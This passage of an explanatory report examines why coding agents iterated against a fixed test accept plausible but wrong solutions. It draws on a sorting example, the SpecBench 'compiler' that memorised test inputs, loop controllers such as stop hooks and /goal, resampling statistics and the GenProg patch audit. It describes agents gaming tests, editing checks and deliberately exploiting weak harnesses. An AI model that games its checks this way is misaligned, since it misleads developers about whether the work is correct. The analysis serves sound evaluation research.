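# Why iterating an agent against a fixed completion check yields plausible but wrong solutions

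## The loop, the check and the intended behaviour

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and use the output. Developers increasingly give an agent a task and a test it can run itself, and let it work until the test passes. This saves them from inspecting every draft, but it means the test alone determines when the work is finished, and a program can pass a test and still be wrong. Researchers first measured this problem in automated program repair, in which software searches for code changes that fix a bug. One repair tool, GenProg, produced patches that passed their tests by deleting features. Language-model agents have the same problem, and their runs now last for hours.

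### One run of the loop

*Loop engineering* (2026), by the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, defines a loop as an agent repeating cycles of work until a stop condition holds. In each cycle, according to the Claude Code documentation, the agent does the work, runs the check, reads the result, and starts again unless the check has passed. Almost anything with a readable result can serve as the check, such as a test suite, a build, a script that compares output with a stored sample, or a screenshot compared with a design. The *completion check* is the fixed test or condition that, when it passes, ends the loop and marks the task as done.

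Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and writes a check with three lists: [2, 1], [1, 3, 2] and [3, 2, 1]. The agent's first draft goes through the list once from left to right, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. When the agent runs the check, the first two lists come out sorted, but [3, 2, 1] comes out as [2, 1, 3]. The agent then changes the function to go through the list twice. All three lists now come out sorted, so the loop stops.

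The function is still wrong. Given [4, 3, 2, 1], it returns [2, 1, 3, 4]. Two walks through the list will sort any list of up to three numbers, but they sort a longer list only if no number has more than two larger numbers ahead of it. The agent behaved as expected. It fixed the failure it was shown, and once the check passed, it had no other failure to work on.

Two other functions would also have ended the loop. A *full sorter* keeps walking through the list until a walk makes no swap, so it sorts every list. A *lookup table* stores the sorted version of each of the three test lists, returns that version when given the matching test list, and returns any other list unchanged.

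The *intended behaviour* is everything the task setter wants the program to do, including what no test covers. A *correct* solution has the intended behaviour. A *plausible* solution passes the completion check, whether or not it is correct. All three functions are plausible, but only the full sorter is correct. The two-walk sorter and the lookup table are *false positives*, which are wrong solutions that the check accepts.

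Both of them *overfit*: they pass the tests in a way that does not carry over to untested behaviour. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of a stated objective while missing its purpose. The lookup table does this, and so would an agent that deleted [3, 2, 1] from the check, although deleting a test is not overfitting. Neither term implies intent, since a repair tool that mutates code blindly can also stumble on a program that games its tests. *Deliberate shortcut* fits only where the agent's actions or words show that it knew what it was doing. Lookup tables also turn up outside toy examples. In *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks for agents, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs.

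### What a test suite leaves open

Each test checks a program's output on one input, so the three lists in the check leave its output on every other list unconstrained. For example, the numbers 1 to 4 can be ordered in 24 ways, none of which appears in the check. Even a function that only rearranges its input could return each of those 24 lists in any of 24 orders without affecting the result of the check. That allows 24<sup>24</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>33</sup>, different behaviours on these 24 lists alone, and only one of them is sorting.

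Adding [4, 3, 2, 1] to the check would catch the two-walk sorter, but a three-walk sorter or a lookup table with a fourth row would still pass. Lists can be any length, so a finite test suite can only sample them. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about large systems, where visible tests check a finite set of behaviours, mostly one feature at a time, and a program can score well on them without implementing the rules its features have to share.

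Nearly all of those 10<sup>33</sup> functions are nonsense that no agent would write, so the count alone proves less than it seems to. *Test adequacy* is how well a suite separates correct programs from wrong ones. In practice, it depends on which programs the agent is likely to propose and how many of the wrong ones the suite rejects. Three short lists are an adequate suite for an agent that always calls the language's built-in sort. A *weak proxy* is an acceptance test that checks for something less than correct output, such as the program exiting normally. The one-walk draft would have passed such a test in the first round, and so would a function that returned its input unchanged.

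Someone has to test an accepted program on cases outside the completion check to find out that it is wrong. *Visible tests* are tests whose results the agent can use while it works, even if it cannot read their source. *Held-out tests* are tests of the same task whose results the agent never sees during the loop. For a SQL database, Zhao and colleagues use visible tests that separately exercise joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and held-out tests that combine these operations in a single query. The written specification already covers everything the held-out tests require. The *visible-to-held-out gap*, which Zhao and colleagues call the reward hacking gap, is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests.

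With all 24 orderings of four numbers as the held-out suite, the three functions come out like this:

| Function | Visible lists passed | Held-out lists passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sorter | 3 of 3 | 24 of 24 | 0 points |
| Two-walk sorter | 3 of 3 | 18 of 24 | 25 points |
| Lookup table | 3 of 3 | 1 of 24 | 96 points |

The gap in the last column measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program, but judging the agent's motive requires other evidence. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as the agent gaming its tests, which seems too hasty. A function that sorted the first three positions of a list and ignored the others by mistake would pass 6 of the 24 orderings, a gap of 75 points with no gaming.

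Held-out tests are also a sample, so they can miss faults. A single random four-number list would miss the fault in the two-walk sorter three times out of four. The tests are also based on a specification, which may poorly describe what the person wanted. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) describes writing half a page of notes for a productivity tool, then having one agent loop turn the notes into specifications and a second loop build the program from them. He read neither the specifications nor the code. The output was bad, and when he went back to the specifications he found them "way off base", so held-out tests faithful to them would have approved the wrong program.

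### What ends the loop in today's agents

In the simplest form, the developer prompts the agent to run the tests and keep going until they pass, but nothing outside the agent enforces the request. The other forms add an *outer loop*, a controller that restarts or redirects the agent until the completion check passes or the budget runs out. These forms differ a good deal in what the controller examines.

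A stop hook is a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish its turn. If the script fails, the agent has to continue, so a hook that runs the tests normally keeps the agent working until they pass. However, Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code overrides the hook after eight blocks in a row and lets the turn end, so a run can still finish with failing tests.

To set a goal condition, the developer types `/goal` and a sentence such as "all tests in test/auth pass". According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a second, smaller model then reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible. This evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so it can't tell whether the tests pass unless their output is in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises developers to write conditions that the agent's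 own output can demonstrate. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, warns developers not to mistake the evaluator for a reviewer, because it only compares the transcript with the stated rules and doesn't assess whether the work is good.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a command of the same name, which became generally available on 21 May 2026 (gihyo.jp, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. Codex can then work for many hours, and it stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition, according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*. The agent could therefore be wrong about whether it has met the condition, even if the condition is a good one.

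In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) calls the Codex command OpenAI's version of the "Ralph" loop, a technique the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025. The original loop is one line of shell script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt file to an agent, with no stopping rule. Dex reports that an uninterrupted loop leads to what Huntley calls "overbaking", where the agent starts adding things nobody asked for, such as post-quantum cryptography.

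Later versions put a check inside the loop. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent picks an unfinished item from a task list, implements it, runs the tests, commits the code if they pass, marks the item as done, and starts the next item with an empty memory. Osmani states that passing tests is a proxy for meeting the specification. The plugin described in Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* uses a stop hook to feed the prompt back in until the agent prints an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches an iteration limit. Unless the developer adds a test run, the only check on completion is the agent's own claim that it has finished.

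Tree search keeps several versions of the program. Zhao and colleagues test AIDE, which treats each version as a node in a tree, picks the most promising one and has the agent branch from it with a new draft, a repair or an improvement. They compare it with two simpler controllers. Linear, which they take from Huntley, refines a single version and returns the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps whichever version has scored best on the visible tests so far. Selecting by score can fail when the tests don't distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one. On the three lists above, the full sorter and the lookup table both score 100%.

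Any of these controllers can also fail more crudely if the agent edits the check. For bug fixes, Anthropic's training material advises developers to commit a failing test first, then block changes to test files while the agent works. The agent's rule is to fix the code, not the test. This block stops an agent from deleting [3, 2, 1], but it doesn't stop the two-walk sorter or the lookup table, because neither changes the test file.

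### Three meanings of "longer"

People who worry about long agent runs can mean at least three things by "long", and the evidence on each is different.

*Loop length* is the number of attempt-and-check rounds in one run. The sorting run above had two. Each round starts from the code the last one left, and usually from its failure message too, so a developer who writes "stop after 20 turns" into a goal is capping something close to loop length. The number of *independent attempts* is how many times the agent starts afresh, without knowledge of its other attempts. In an example from Anthropic's guide to loops, agents explore three fixes for a bug in separate copies of the code, and a judge reviews them. The *size of the task* is how much code the finished job requires, however many rounds the agent takes.

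Actual systems blur these distinctions. A Ralph loop wipes the agent's memory at every restart but keeps the files, so each restart builds on the last even though the attempts look independent. If the loop is working through a task list, fifty iterations may be fifty small tasks that each passed on the first try, which makes the loop length for each task one. AIDE falls in between because an agent on one branch gets no information about neighbouring branches, though all of them may descend from the same flawed draft. Vendors like to advertise hours of running time, which could reflect any of the three.

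In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. InfoQ (2026) reports that he described the method as "sticking Claude in a simple loop". Because the agents shared one codebase, this was a single attempt, which isn't enough to tell whether the number of rounds or the size of the job caused any miscompilation. Carlini himself worried about the check. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* quotes him as writing that the task verifier must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agent will solve the wrong problem.

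Zhao and colleagues separate the quantities better. They measure task size by the lines of code in a reference solution, from about 1,500 for a parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel, and count search steps separately. But their nine shortest tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the eight longest average 45,600 lines and 54 tests. The number of tests per thousand lines drops from about ten to about one, so comparing small tasks with large ones also compares denser checks with sparser ones.

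Which makes wrong acceptances more common: more rounds, more independent attempts, or a bigger task? How much does their frequency depend instead on the check, including how much behaviour it samples, whether it examines the output at all, and whether the agent can see or change it?

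## What probability predicts when attempts repeat until a check passes

The simplest case to analyze is a controller that requests fresh attempts until one passes. We assume for now that the attempts are independent and that the agent's chances never change. Coding agents rarely work like this, but even here wrong acceptances can become more common with repetition, although the agent neither gets worse nor cheats.

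### One task

Each attempt at a task is correct and passes the check with probability *c*, is wrong but passes with probability *w*, or fails the check, in which case the controller requests another attempt. In the sorting example, *c* is the chance that the agent writes the full sorter, and *w* is the chance that it writes the two-walk sorter, the lookup table or some other false positive.

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *c* − *w*, so *K* attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The chance that at least one of them passes is therefore

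1 − (1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*K*</sup>

which approaches 1 as *K* grows. For the loop to end with a correct program on attempt *k*, the first *k* − 1 attempts must fail and the next must be correct. That has probability (1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> × *c*, and adding it up for every *k* from 1 to *K* gives

[*c* / (*c* + *w*)] × [1 − (1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*K*</sup>]

The right-hand factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, so the left-hand factor, *c*/(*c* + *w*), is the share of accepted programs that are correct. This share doesn't depend on *K*. With *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.05, about 91% of accepted programs are correct, whether the controller allows one attempt or a thousand.

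On a single task, then, more attempts make an acceptance more likely but don't change the probability that the accepted program is correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula and proves that it also holds for a controller that runs all *K* attempts and returns one of the passing programs at random. The average number of attempts until something passes is 1/(*c* + *w*), a result that Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give in slightly different notation. A check that lets more wrong programs through has a larger *w*, so the loop finishes sooner. A quick finish may therefore mean that the task was easy or that the check was bad.

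### Easy and hard tasks together

Developers give agents many tasks, and *c* and *w* differ from one task to the next. Suppose half of a batch is easy, with *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.05, and half is hard, with *c* = 0.001 and *w* = 0.02. In any one attempt, a false positive is actually less likely on a hard task. But correct programs are so rare there that 95% of the accepted ones are wrong, compared with 9% on the easy tasks. Here is what happens to 10,000 such tasks if the controller gives up on a task after *K* failures:

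| Attempts allowed (*K*) | Accepted programs | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,855 | 2,505 | 350 | 12% |
| 10 | 5,954 | 4,589 | 1,365 | 23% |
| 100 | 9,401 | 4,755 | 4,646 | 49% |
| No limit | 10,000 | 4,784 | 5,216 | 52% |

The agent and the check are the same in every row, but the mix of tasks being attempted changes. An easy task takes 1.8 attempts on average, and after ten attempts only about two of the 5,000 easy tasks are still being attempted. A hard task takes 48 on average, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where wrong passes outnumber right ones by twenty to one. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 adds 166 correct programs and 3,281 wrong ones.

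Late acceptances are wrong more often than the running total suggests. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 12% are wrong, compared with 93% of those that pass on the tenth. More failures before a pass are therefore a reason to trust it less, though how strong a reason depends on how sharply the tasks divide.

Language models show this kind of divide. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time, so ten independent tries would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard. The measured rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a similar effect in training data that developers collect by keeping solutions that pass a check. The chance that a given accepted solution is wrong doesn't depend on how many solutions developers sample. But heavy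 sampling acts as a "probability amplifier" that brings in more solutions to very hard problems, and those solutions are the most likely to be false positives.

Better tests help less as the limit on attempts rises. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that extra tests cut the average share of incorrect solutions passing every test roughly fourfold, from 8.27% to 2.11%. Cutting *w* fourfold in the example above would lower the wrong share from 23% to 7% at ten attempts, from 49% to 28% at a hundred, and from 52% to 43% with no limit. The last drop is small because *w* on the hard tasks would still be five times *c*. Extra tests can also reject good solutions. On 134 of the 257 problems with generated tests, they lowered the pass rate of the solutions used as positive controls.

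### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub bug reports and feature requests. The share of issues with at least one passing attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time reached 43%. They counted any attempt that passed the tests as a solution. In the notation above, they measured 1 − (1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*K*</sup>, which increases with false positives as well as with correct programs.

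Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured *c*/(*c* + *w*) instead. Their completion check was the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. They then ran the passing programs on the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which were correct. Most models wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

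Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B's program also converted each number to an integer, which the original tests couldn't detect because their lists held only integers. Stroebl and colleagues trace most of the effect to tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

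If a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs, no number of attempts lets the weak model catch up. Several models in the study fell short of GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

The ceiling alone isn't a reason to stop early, since more attempts still produce some extra correct programs. But there is a reason when a wrong program does harm, as a hidden bug in released software does. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as +1, gave a wrong one a penalty, and scored a run with no passing program as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they treated computation as free. In a simplified mathematical model with rates taken from the same data, a penalty of 10 made it best for almost every language model to make no attempts.

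The worked example follows much the same pattern. The best limit is five attempts when the penalty is 1, two when it is 4, and none when it is 10. Stroebl and colleagues don't claim to know the penalty in any real deployment. They also found that the wrong share rose steeply with *K* for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama family, and they have no explanation for the difference.

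Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and functions of a few lines are no longer difficult for current ones. Iyengar tested the claim more recently, although with old models, reusing the HumanEval and MBPP samples from 2024 and adding 80,403 competition programs written by Llama 3 and Gemma models. From 8 to 64 samples per competition problem, the acceptance formula predicted success at up to 8,192 samples with an average error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a simple power law. Across the real checks in the study, predictions that assumed a perfect check were off by 6 to 24 points. These results support the ceiling but don't establish where it lies for a 2026 agent on a large codebase. Iyengar found no public dataset with more than about 25 labelled runs of one agent per SWE-bench issue.

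The two studies' findings about false positives in stronger models are compatible because they measure different things. Iyengar reports that the "false-positive rate" on HumanEval, the share of *wrong attempts* that pass, rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that the wrong share of *accepted programs* falls with ability. Suppose that the weak model is correct on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 90%, and that correct programs always pass. Then *w*, the chance that an attempt is wrong but passes, is 0.9 × 0.015, or about 0.014, for the weak model and 0.1 × 0.31, or 0.031, for the strong one. But the wrong share of accepted programs is 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one, because the strong model produces so many more correct programs.

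So a stronger agent should produce fewer wrong acceptances overall, but each of its mistakes is harder for the same tests to catch. On tasks at the edge of its ability, where *c* is small again, the second effect may outweigh the first.

### A larger pool of candidates

In program repair, researchers can directly count the wrong programs that pass a test suite. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 bugs in eight open-source programs. Both tools build a large set of small code changes, called the search space, and test them one at a time. SPR orders the candidates by handwritten rules, and Prophet by a statistical model of patches that human developers wrote.

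For seven of the eight programs, there were typically hundreds to a thousand plausible patches for every correct one. In its standard configuration, for example, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for these programs in runs of up to 12 hours, and 7 were correct. For the eighth program, the PHP interpreter, it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while none of the others has more than 773. That explanation is reasonable, but PHP also differs from the other programs in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests.

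They then enlarged the search space in two ways. The tools could change more statements (2,000 instead of 200), and they could write more complicated conditions and replacement expressions. This made the space more than twelve times as large and put a correct patch within reach for five more bugs. Yet Prophet fixed fewer of them:

| Prophet's result | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
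| Bugs with a correct patch somewhere in the space | 19 | 24 |
| Correct patch passed first | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

In the larger space, useless candidates used up more of the time, which corresponds to a lower *c* + *w*, and more wrong patches came up before the correct ones, which corresponds to a lower *c*/(*c* + *w*). The richer conditions had the clearest effect on this ratio. Outside PHP, adding them to the standard space raised the number of plausible patches Prophet found from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from 7 to 6.

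Enlarging the space changes what the tool proposes, and therefore changes *c* and *w*, whereas allowing more attempts does not. An agent that may rewrite any file and add any condition has a much larger space than Prophet had. It also draws on much more knowledge of what sensible fixes look like, and Long and Rinard found that this kind of knowledge, which comes from outside the tests, matters. If a developer reviewed up to ten plausible patches for each bug in Prophet's order, they would find correct patches for 5 bugs outside PHP, compared with 2.1 on average in random order. The order made less difference for PHP, where the tests were stronger and the figures were 11 and 10.4.

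### When attempts are not independent

An agent in a loop normally sees why its last attempt failed, so *c* and *w* change from round to round. A program that passes in round *k* is wrong with probability *w<sub>k</sub>*/(*c<sub>k</sub>* + *w<sub>k</sub>*), where *c<sub>k</sub>* and *w<sub>k</sub>* are the values in that round. This probability rises if the feedback increases *w* proportionally more than *c*, and falls if it increases *c* proportionally more.

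For the hard task, *c* = 0.001 and *w* = 0.02. If a failure message raises *c* tenfold and leaves *w* unchanged, the wrong share falls from 95% to 67%. If it raises both tenfold, the average wait for an acceptance drops from 48 attempts to about five, which a developer would see as a dramatic improvement, but the wrong share stays at 95%.

Either result is plausible. A failing test often exposes a real misunderstanding, and correcting it also repairs behaviour that no test covers. Brown and colleagues expected feedback from running the code to improve solutions, though they kept their attempts separate and didn't measure this. But a failure message also describes one particular input, and the agent can pass the test by changing what the code does on that input and little else. The two-walk sorter came from a fix of this kind. Probability theory can't determine which effect is larger, so experiments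 are needed to measure it.

Repetition can also raise *w* without the agent learning anything. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same code. If a wrong program passes a flaky test one time in ten, an agent that submits it ten times has a 65% chance of passing at least once.

The check and the attempts may also share a mistake. In *Verification Trap* (2026), the model that writes the tests works from the same false premise about the task as the model that writes the code. Using more of these tests to choose among 64 candidates helped only a little, because the added tests contained the same mistake.

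Iyengar found something similar with language models as judges. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third passed at least six of eight judges. Replacing a single judge call with a majority vote over nine calls increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by only 3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased that of correct answers by 7%. Extra checks are worth adding if they make different mistakes, but adding more checks doesn't make their mistakes differ.

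### Choosing the highest score

Some controllers score several programs and keep the best instead of stopping at the first pass. This adds another source of error, called the winner's curse, because the program with the top score tends to be one whose score was too high. Suppose 100 programs are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score overstates its program's quality by about 12.5 points on average. With ten programs, the average overstatement is about 7.7 points.

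An inflated score doesn't necessarily lead to a worse choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which does no harm because it still ranks every program correctly. Selection can do harm when the errors favour particular kinds of program. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

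The size of the rare, large errors helps determine whether stronger selection stops improving quality or lowers it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as true quality plus an error. With normally distributed errors, strong selection causes only a weak version of the problem. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the top scores go to programs whose errors happened to raise their scores, and among those programs a higher score can mean lower quality.

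Both outcomes appear in practice. Iyengar selected answers by a combined score called Weaver. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, worse than using a single judge call. A developer may not be able to tell from a short trial which kind of score they have. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy with few samples generally can't predict accuracy with many. They also show two checks that perform alike on a mathematics question at first and then diverge.

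The gains from selection also tend to run out early. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) found that the median accuracy curve across 185 sets of scored answers was within about 3 points of its best value after ten samples. A controller can also hedge by picking at random among the high scorers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with 75 candidates in models that control robots and found that it helped only modestly.

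For code, the score is usually the share of tests passed, so correct and wrong programs can tie at 100%. If the controller picks one of the tied programs at random, the chance that the program is correct is *c*/(*c* + *w*), the same as when the loop stops at the first pass.

This family of problems is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of the law into four variants. *Regressional* Goodhart, where the measure and the goal are imperfectly related, covers the winner's curse and adds no new prediction here, but the other three variants do.

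In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal only within the usual range. A test suite that catches ordinary programmers' mistakes may be useless against a program no programmer would write, such as the lookup-table "compiler" in SpecBench. This suggests that *w* could jump when a search starts to reach strange programs, and that testing on ordinary programs would not predict the jump.

*Causal* Goodhart applies when the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are longer because they are more informative. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a programmer who understands the task will usually write code that is correct and passes the tests, but an agent that works directly on a failing test can pass it without understanding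 the task. If this is common, feedback about specific test inputs should produce more overfitting than the same number of independent attempts.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent deliberately games the measure. When an agent does this, *w* depends on what it can see and change, as well as on how often it makes mistakes that the tests happen to miss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned in 2022 that its results might not hold for such systems, because the models it tested weren't capable enough to attempt this.

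### Predictions that experiments can test

Most of these predictions require held-out tests, which remain informative only as long as nobody uses their results to choose between runs.

- With independent attempts at a single task, the correct share of accepted programs should stay the same however many attempts the controller allows. If it changes, the attempts aren't independent or the controller is selecting on something besides a pass.
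- Across a mixed batch of tasks, the wrong share should rise with the limit, and programs that pass late should be wrong more often than programs that pass early. Both effects should mostly disappear when researchers compare tasks with similar *c* and *w*.
- Stronger tests should reduce wrong acceptances most, in proportion, when the limit is low. They should also make runs longer, because fewer attempts pass.
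- Feedback should raise the held-out pass rate if it mainly helps the agent understand the task. If it mainly helps the agent satisfy particular test inputs, the visible pass rate should rise while the held-out rate lags behind.
- Keeping the highest scorer from a larger pool should tend to widen the visible-to-held-out gap when score errors favour some wrong programs. On a given task, the gap should level off once several candidates pass every visible test.
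- If agents game the check deliberately, letting them read or edit the tests should raise *w* sharply, even when the task, the model and the number of rounds stay the same.

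## What inspection of GenProg's accepted patches found

Checking accepted programs by hand is one way to learn how often a loop accepts wrong ones. The first large inspection of this kind covered patches from GenProg, which its developers had published along with the tests used to accept them. GenProg edits a faulty program at random until the tests pass. It uses no language model, so the wrong patches it accepts can't be deliberate shortcuts.

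### How GenProg searches

GenProg starts from a faulty C program and its test suite. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the tests that pass represent behaviour the program has to keep. In the 2012 version, which Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues describe in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, each candidate is a patch, meaning a list of edits to the program's statements. The search runs like this:

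1. GenProg records which statements each test executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1.0, one that both failing and passing tests execute gets 0.1, and one that no test executes gets 0.
2. It makes 40 one-edit patches. For each, it picks a statement at random according to the weights, then deletes it, inserts another statement before it, or replaces it, with equal probability. Any inserted statement is a copy of one from elsewhere in the same program.
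3. It scores each patched program on the failing tests, which count double, and on a random sample of the passing ones. The top scorers then face the full suite.
4. It picks parents from among the better patches, joins their lists of edits in pairs, drops each edit with a probability of one half, and makes a fresh random edit to every patch.
5. It repeats the scoring and recombining until a patch passes every test, or until ten generations or 12 hours have gone by.

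Le Goues and colleagues ran ten such trials on each of 105 defects in eight open-source programs with 10,193 tests in total. They reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the defects, at an average cloud computing cost of $7.32 per repair.

GenProg's creators compared two patches in detail with the developers' own fixes and concluded that GenProg's repairs are "often functionally equivalent to the human patches". Two examples are weak evidence for such a general claim. They also wrote that they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches, and that developers would have to validate any patch before using it.

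### What became of the 414 patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues applied each of GenProg's 414 reported patches, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared the output with the correct output. They then studied the patches that passed this check.

| Program | Accepted by GenProg | Correct output on every test | Correct patch |
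|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 167 | 29 | 2 |
| libtiff | 155 | 18 | 0 |
| The other six | 92 | 63 | 3 |
| Total | 414 | 110 | 5 |

All 414 patches passed the check that GenProg ran, but only 110 produce correct output on every test, which the check was supposed to require. Qi and colleagues call only these 110 "plausible". GenProg had no plausible patch for 37 of the 55 defects, and for another 16 its plausible patches were all wrong. It had a correct patch for the remaining two.

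One of those two, in Python, was a deliberate change of behaviour rather than a bug. The developers had decided to drop support for two-digit years, and GenProg passed the new tests by deleting the code that provided it. GenProg's other success, in PHP, was to remove an obsolete check. Le Goues and colleagues had collected defects by searching project histories for versions that pass tests an earlier version fails, a method that also picks up deliberate changes of behaviour. Qi and colleagues counted 36 such changes among the 105 defects.

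### Checks that misread the result

The 304 implausible patches failed tests already in the suite. GenProg accepted them because its checks were weak proxies for passing those tests and, for PHP, because a patch could interfere with its own evaluation.

PHP's developers wrote their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness, the program that runs the tests and reports the results, ran that script with the patched interpreter. A patch that broke the interpreter could therefore also break the script that tested it. The harness checked only the upper eight bits of the script's exit status and counted zero as a pass. Those bits could be zero if the script crashed or if the patched interpreter ended it early. In the slides for their talk on the audit, Qi and colleagues show an accepted PHP patch that makes the program exit immediately with code 0.

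PHP had by far the largest test suite of the eight programs, yet 138 of its 167 accepted patches failed at least one test. A large suite does not keep out bad patches when the harness misreads the results. Locking the test files would not have helped either, because GenProg left them unchanged and instead changed the interpreter that ran them.

For libtiff, a library for handling TIFF images, the problem was in the test scripts. Of the 78 scripts, 73 checked only that the program exited with code 0, not whether the image it wrote was correct, so GenProg accepted 137 patches that gave wrong output. According to Qi's master's thesis (2015), a longer account of the same audit, the projects' developers wrote the scripts to test code by human programmers, and the GenProg team wrote the harnesses. A programmer fixing an image bug is unlikely to submit a tool that exits cleanly but produces a bad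 image, whereas nothing steers a random search away from one.

PHP and libtiff account for 275 of the 304 patches. A check that compared outputs properly would have rejected all 304 without any new tests.

### Honest tests that covered too little

The other 105 wrong patches give the right output on every test, so reading the results more carefully would not have caught them. Qi and colleagues had to write new tests to expose them.

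Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amount to a single deletion. They remove a statement or block, or they insert a return or exit so that the code after it never runs. Usually, one test exercises a faulty feature and no other test uses it. Deleting the feature makes the failing test pass without causing any other test to fail.

GenProg's search rules push it in this direction. It gives ten times more weight to a statement that only the failing test executes than to one that passing tests also execute, and a third of its edits are deletions. The weighting is a sensible way to find a bug, but when the tests are thin, it also steers deletions toward code whose removal no passing test can reveal.

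One of the libtiff defects was a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The check fired when it should not have, which made one test fail. GenProg's patches removed the check and passed every test, because no test included an input that should have triggered it. Removing the check also reopened a known security hole, CVE-2006-2025, which lets a remote attacker run their own code on the machine.

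The benchmark has 12 tests for gzip, a compression tool. The failing test exposed one case that gzip mishandled when decompressing, and no test covered ordinary decompression. The accepted patches left gzip unable to decompress "non-zero files", by which Qi and colleagues presumably mean any file that isn't empty.

Qi also examined 11 patches from GenProg's first papers, published in 2009, and found nine of them wrong. One patch made the web server nullhttpd return an error message for every POST request, the kind a browser typically sends when someone submits a form. Another made the lookup tool `look` exit before printing anything, and it passed because the correct output in every test was empty. The two correct patches were for demonstration programs of under 30 lines.

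### A tool that can only delete

If nearly all plausible patches are deletions, a tool that only deletes should do about as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, Kali. For a given statement, Kali can force an `if` condition to be always true or always false, insert a return before the statement, or remove it. It ranks statements by how closely they are associated with the failing tests, tries these changes on the top 500, and accepts a patch if all the test outputs are correct. Kali has fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, while GenProg appears to have tens of thousands. Unlike GenProg, Kali also doesn't require users to specify which source file to patch.

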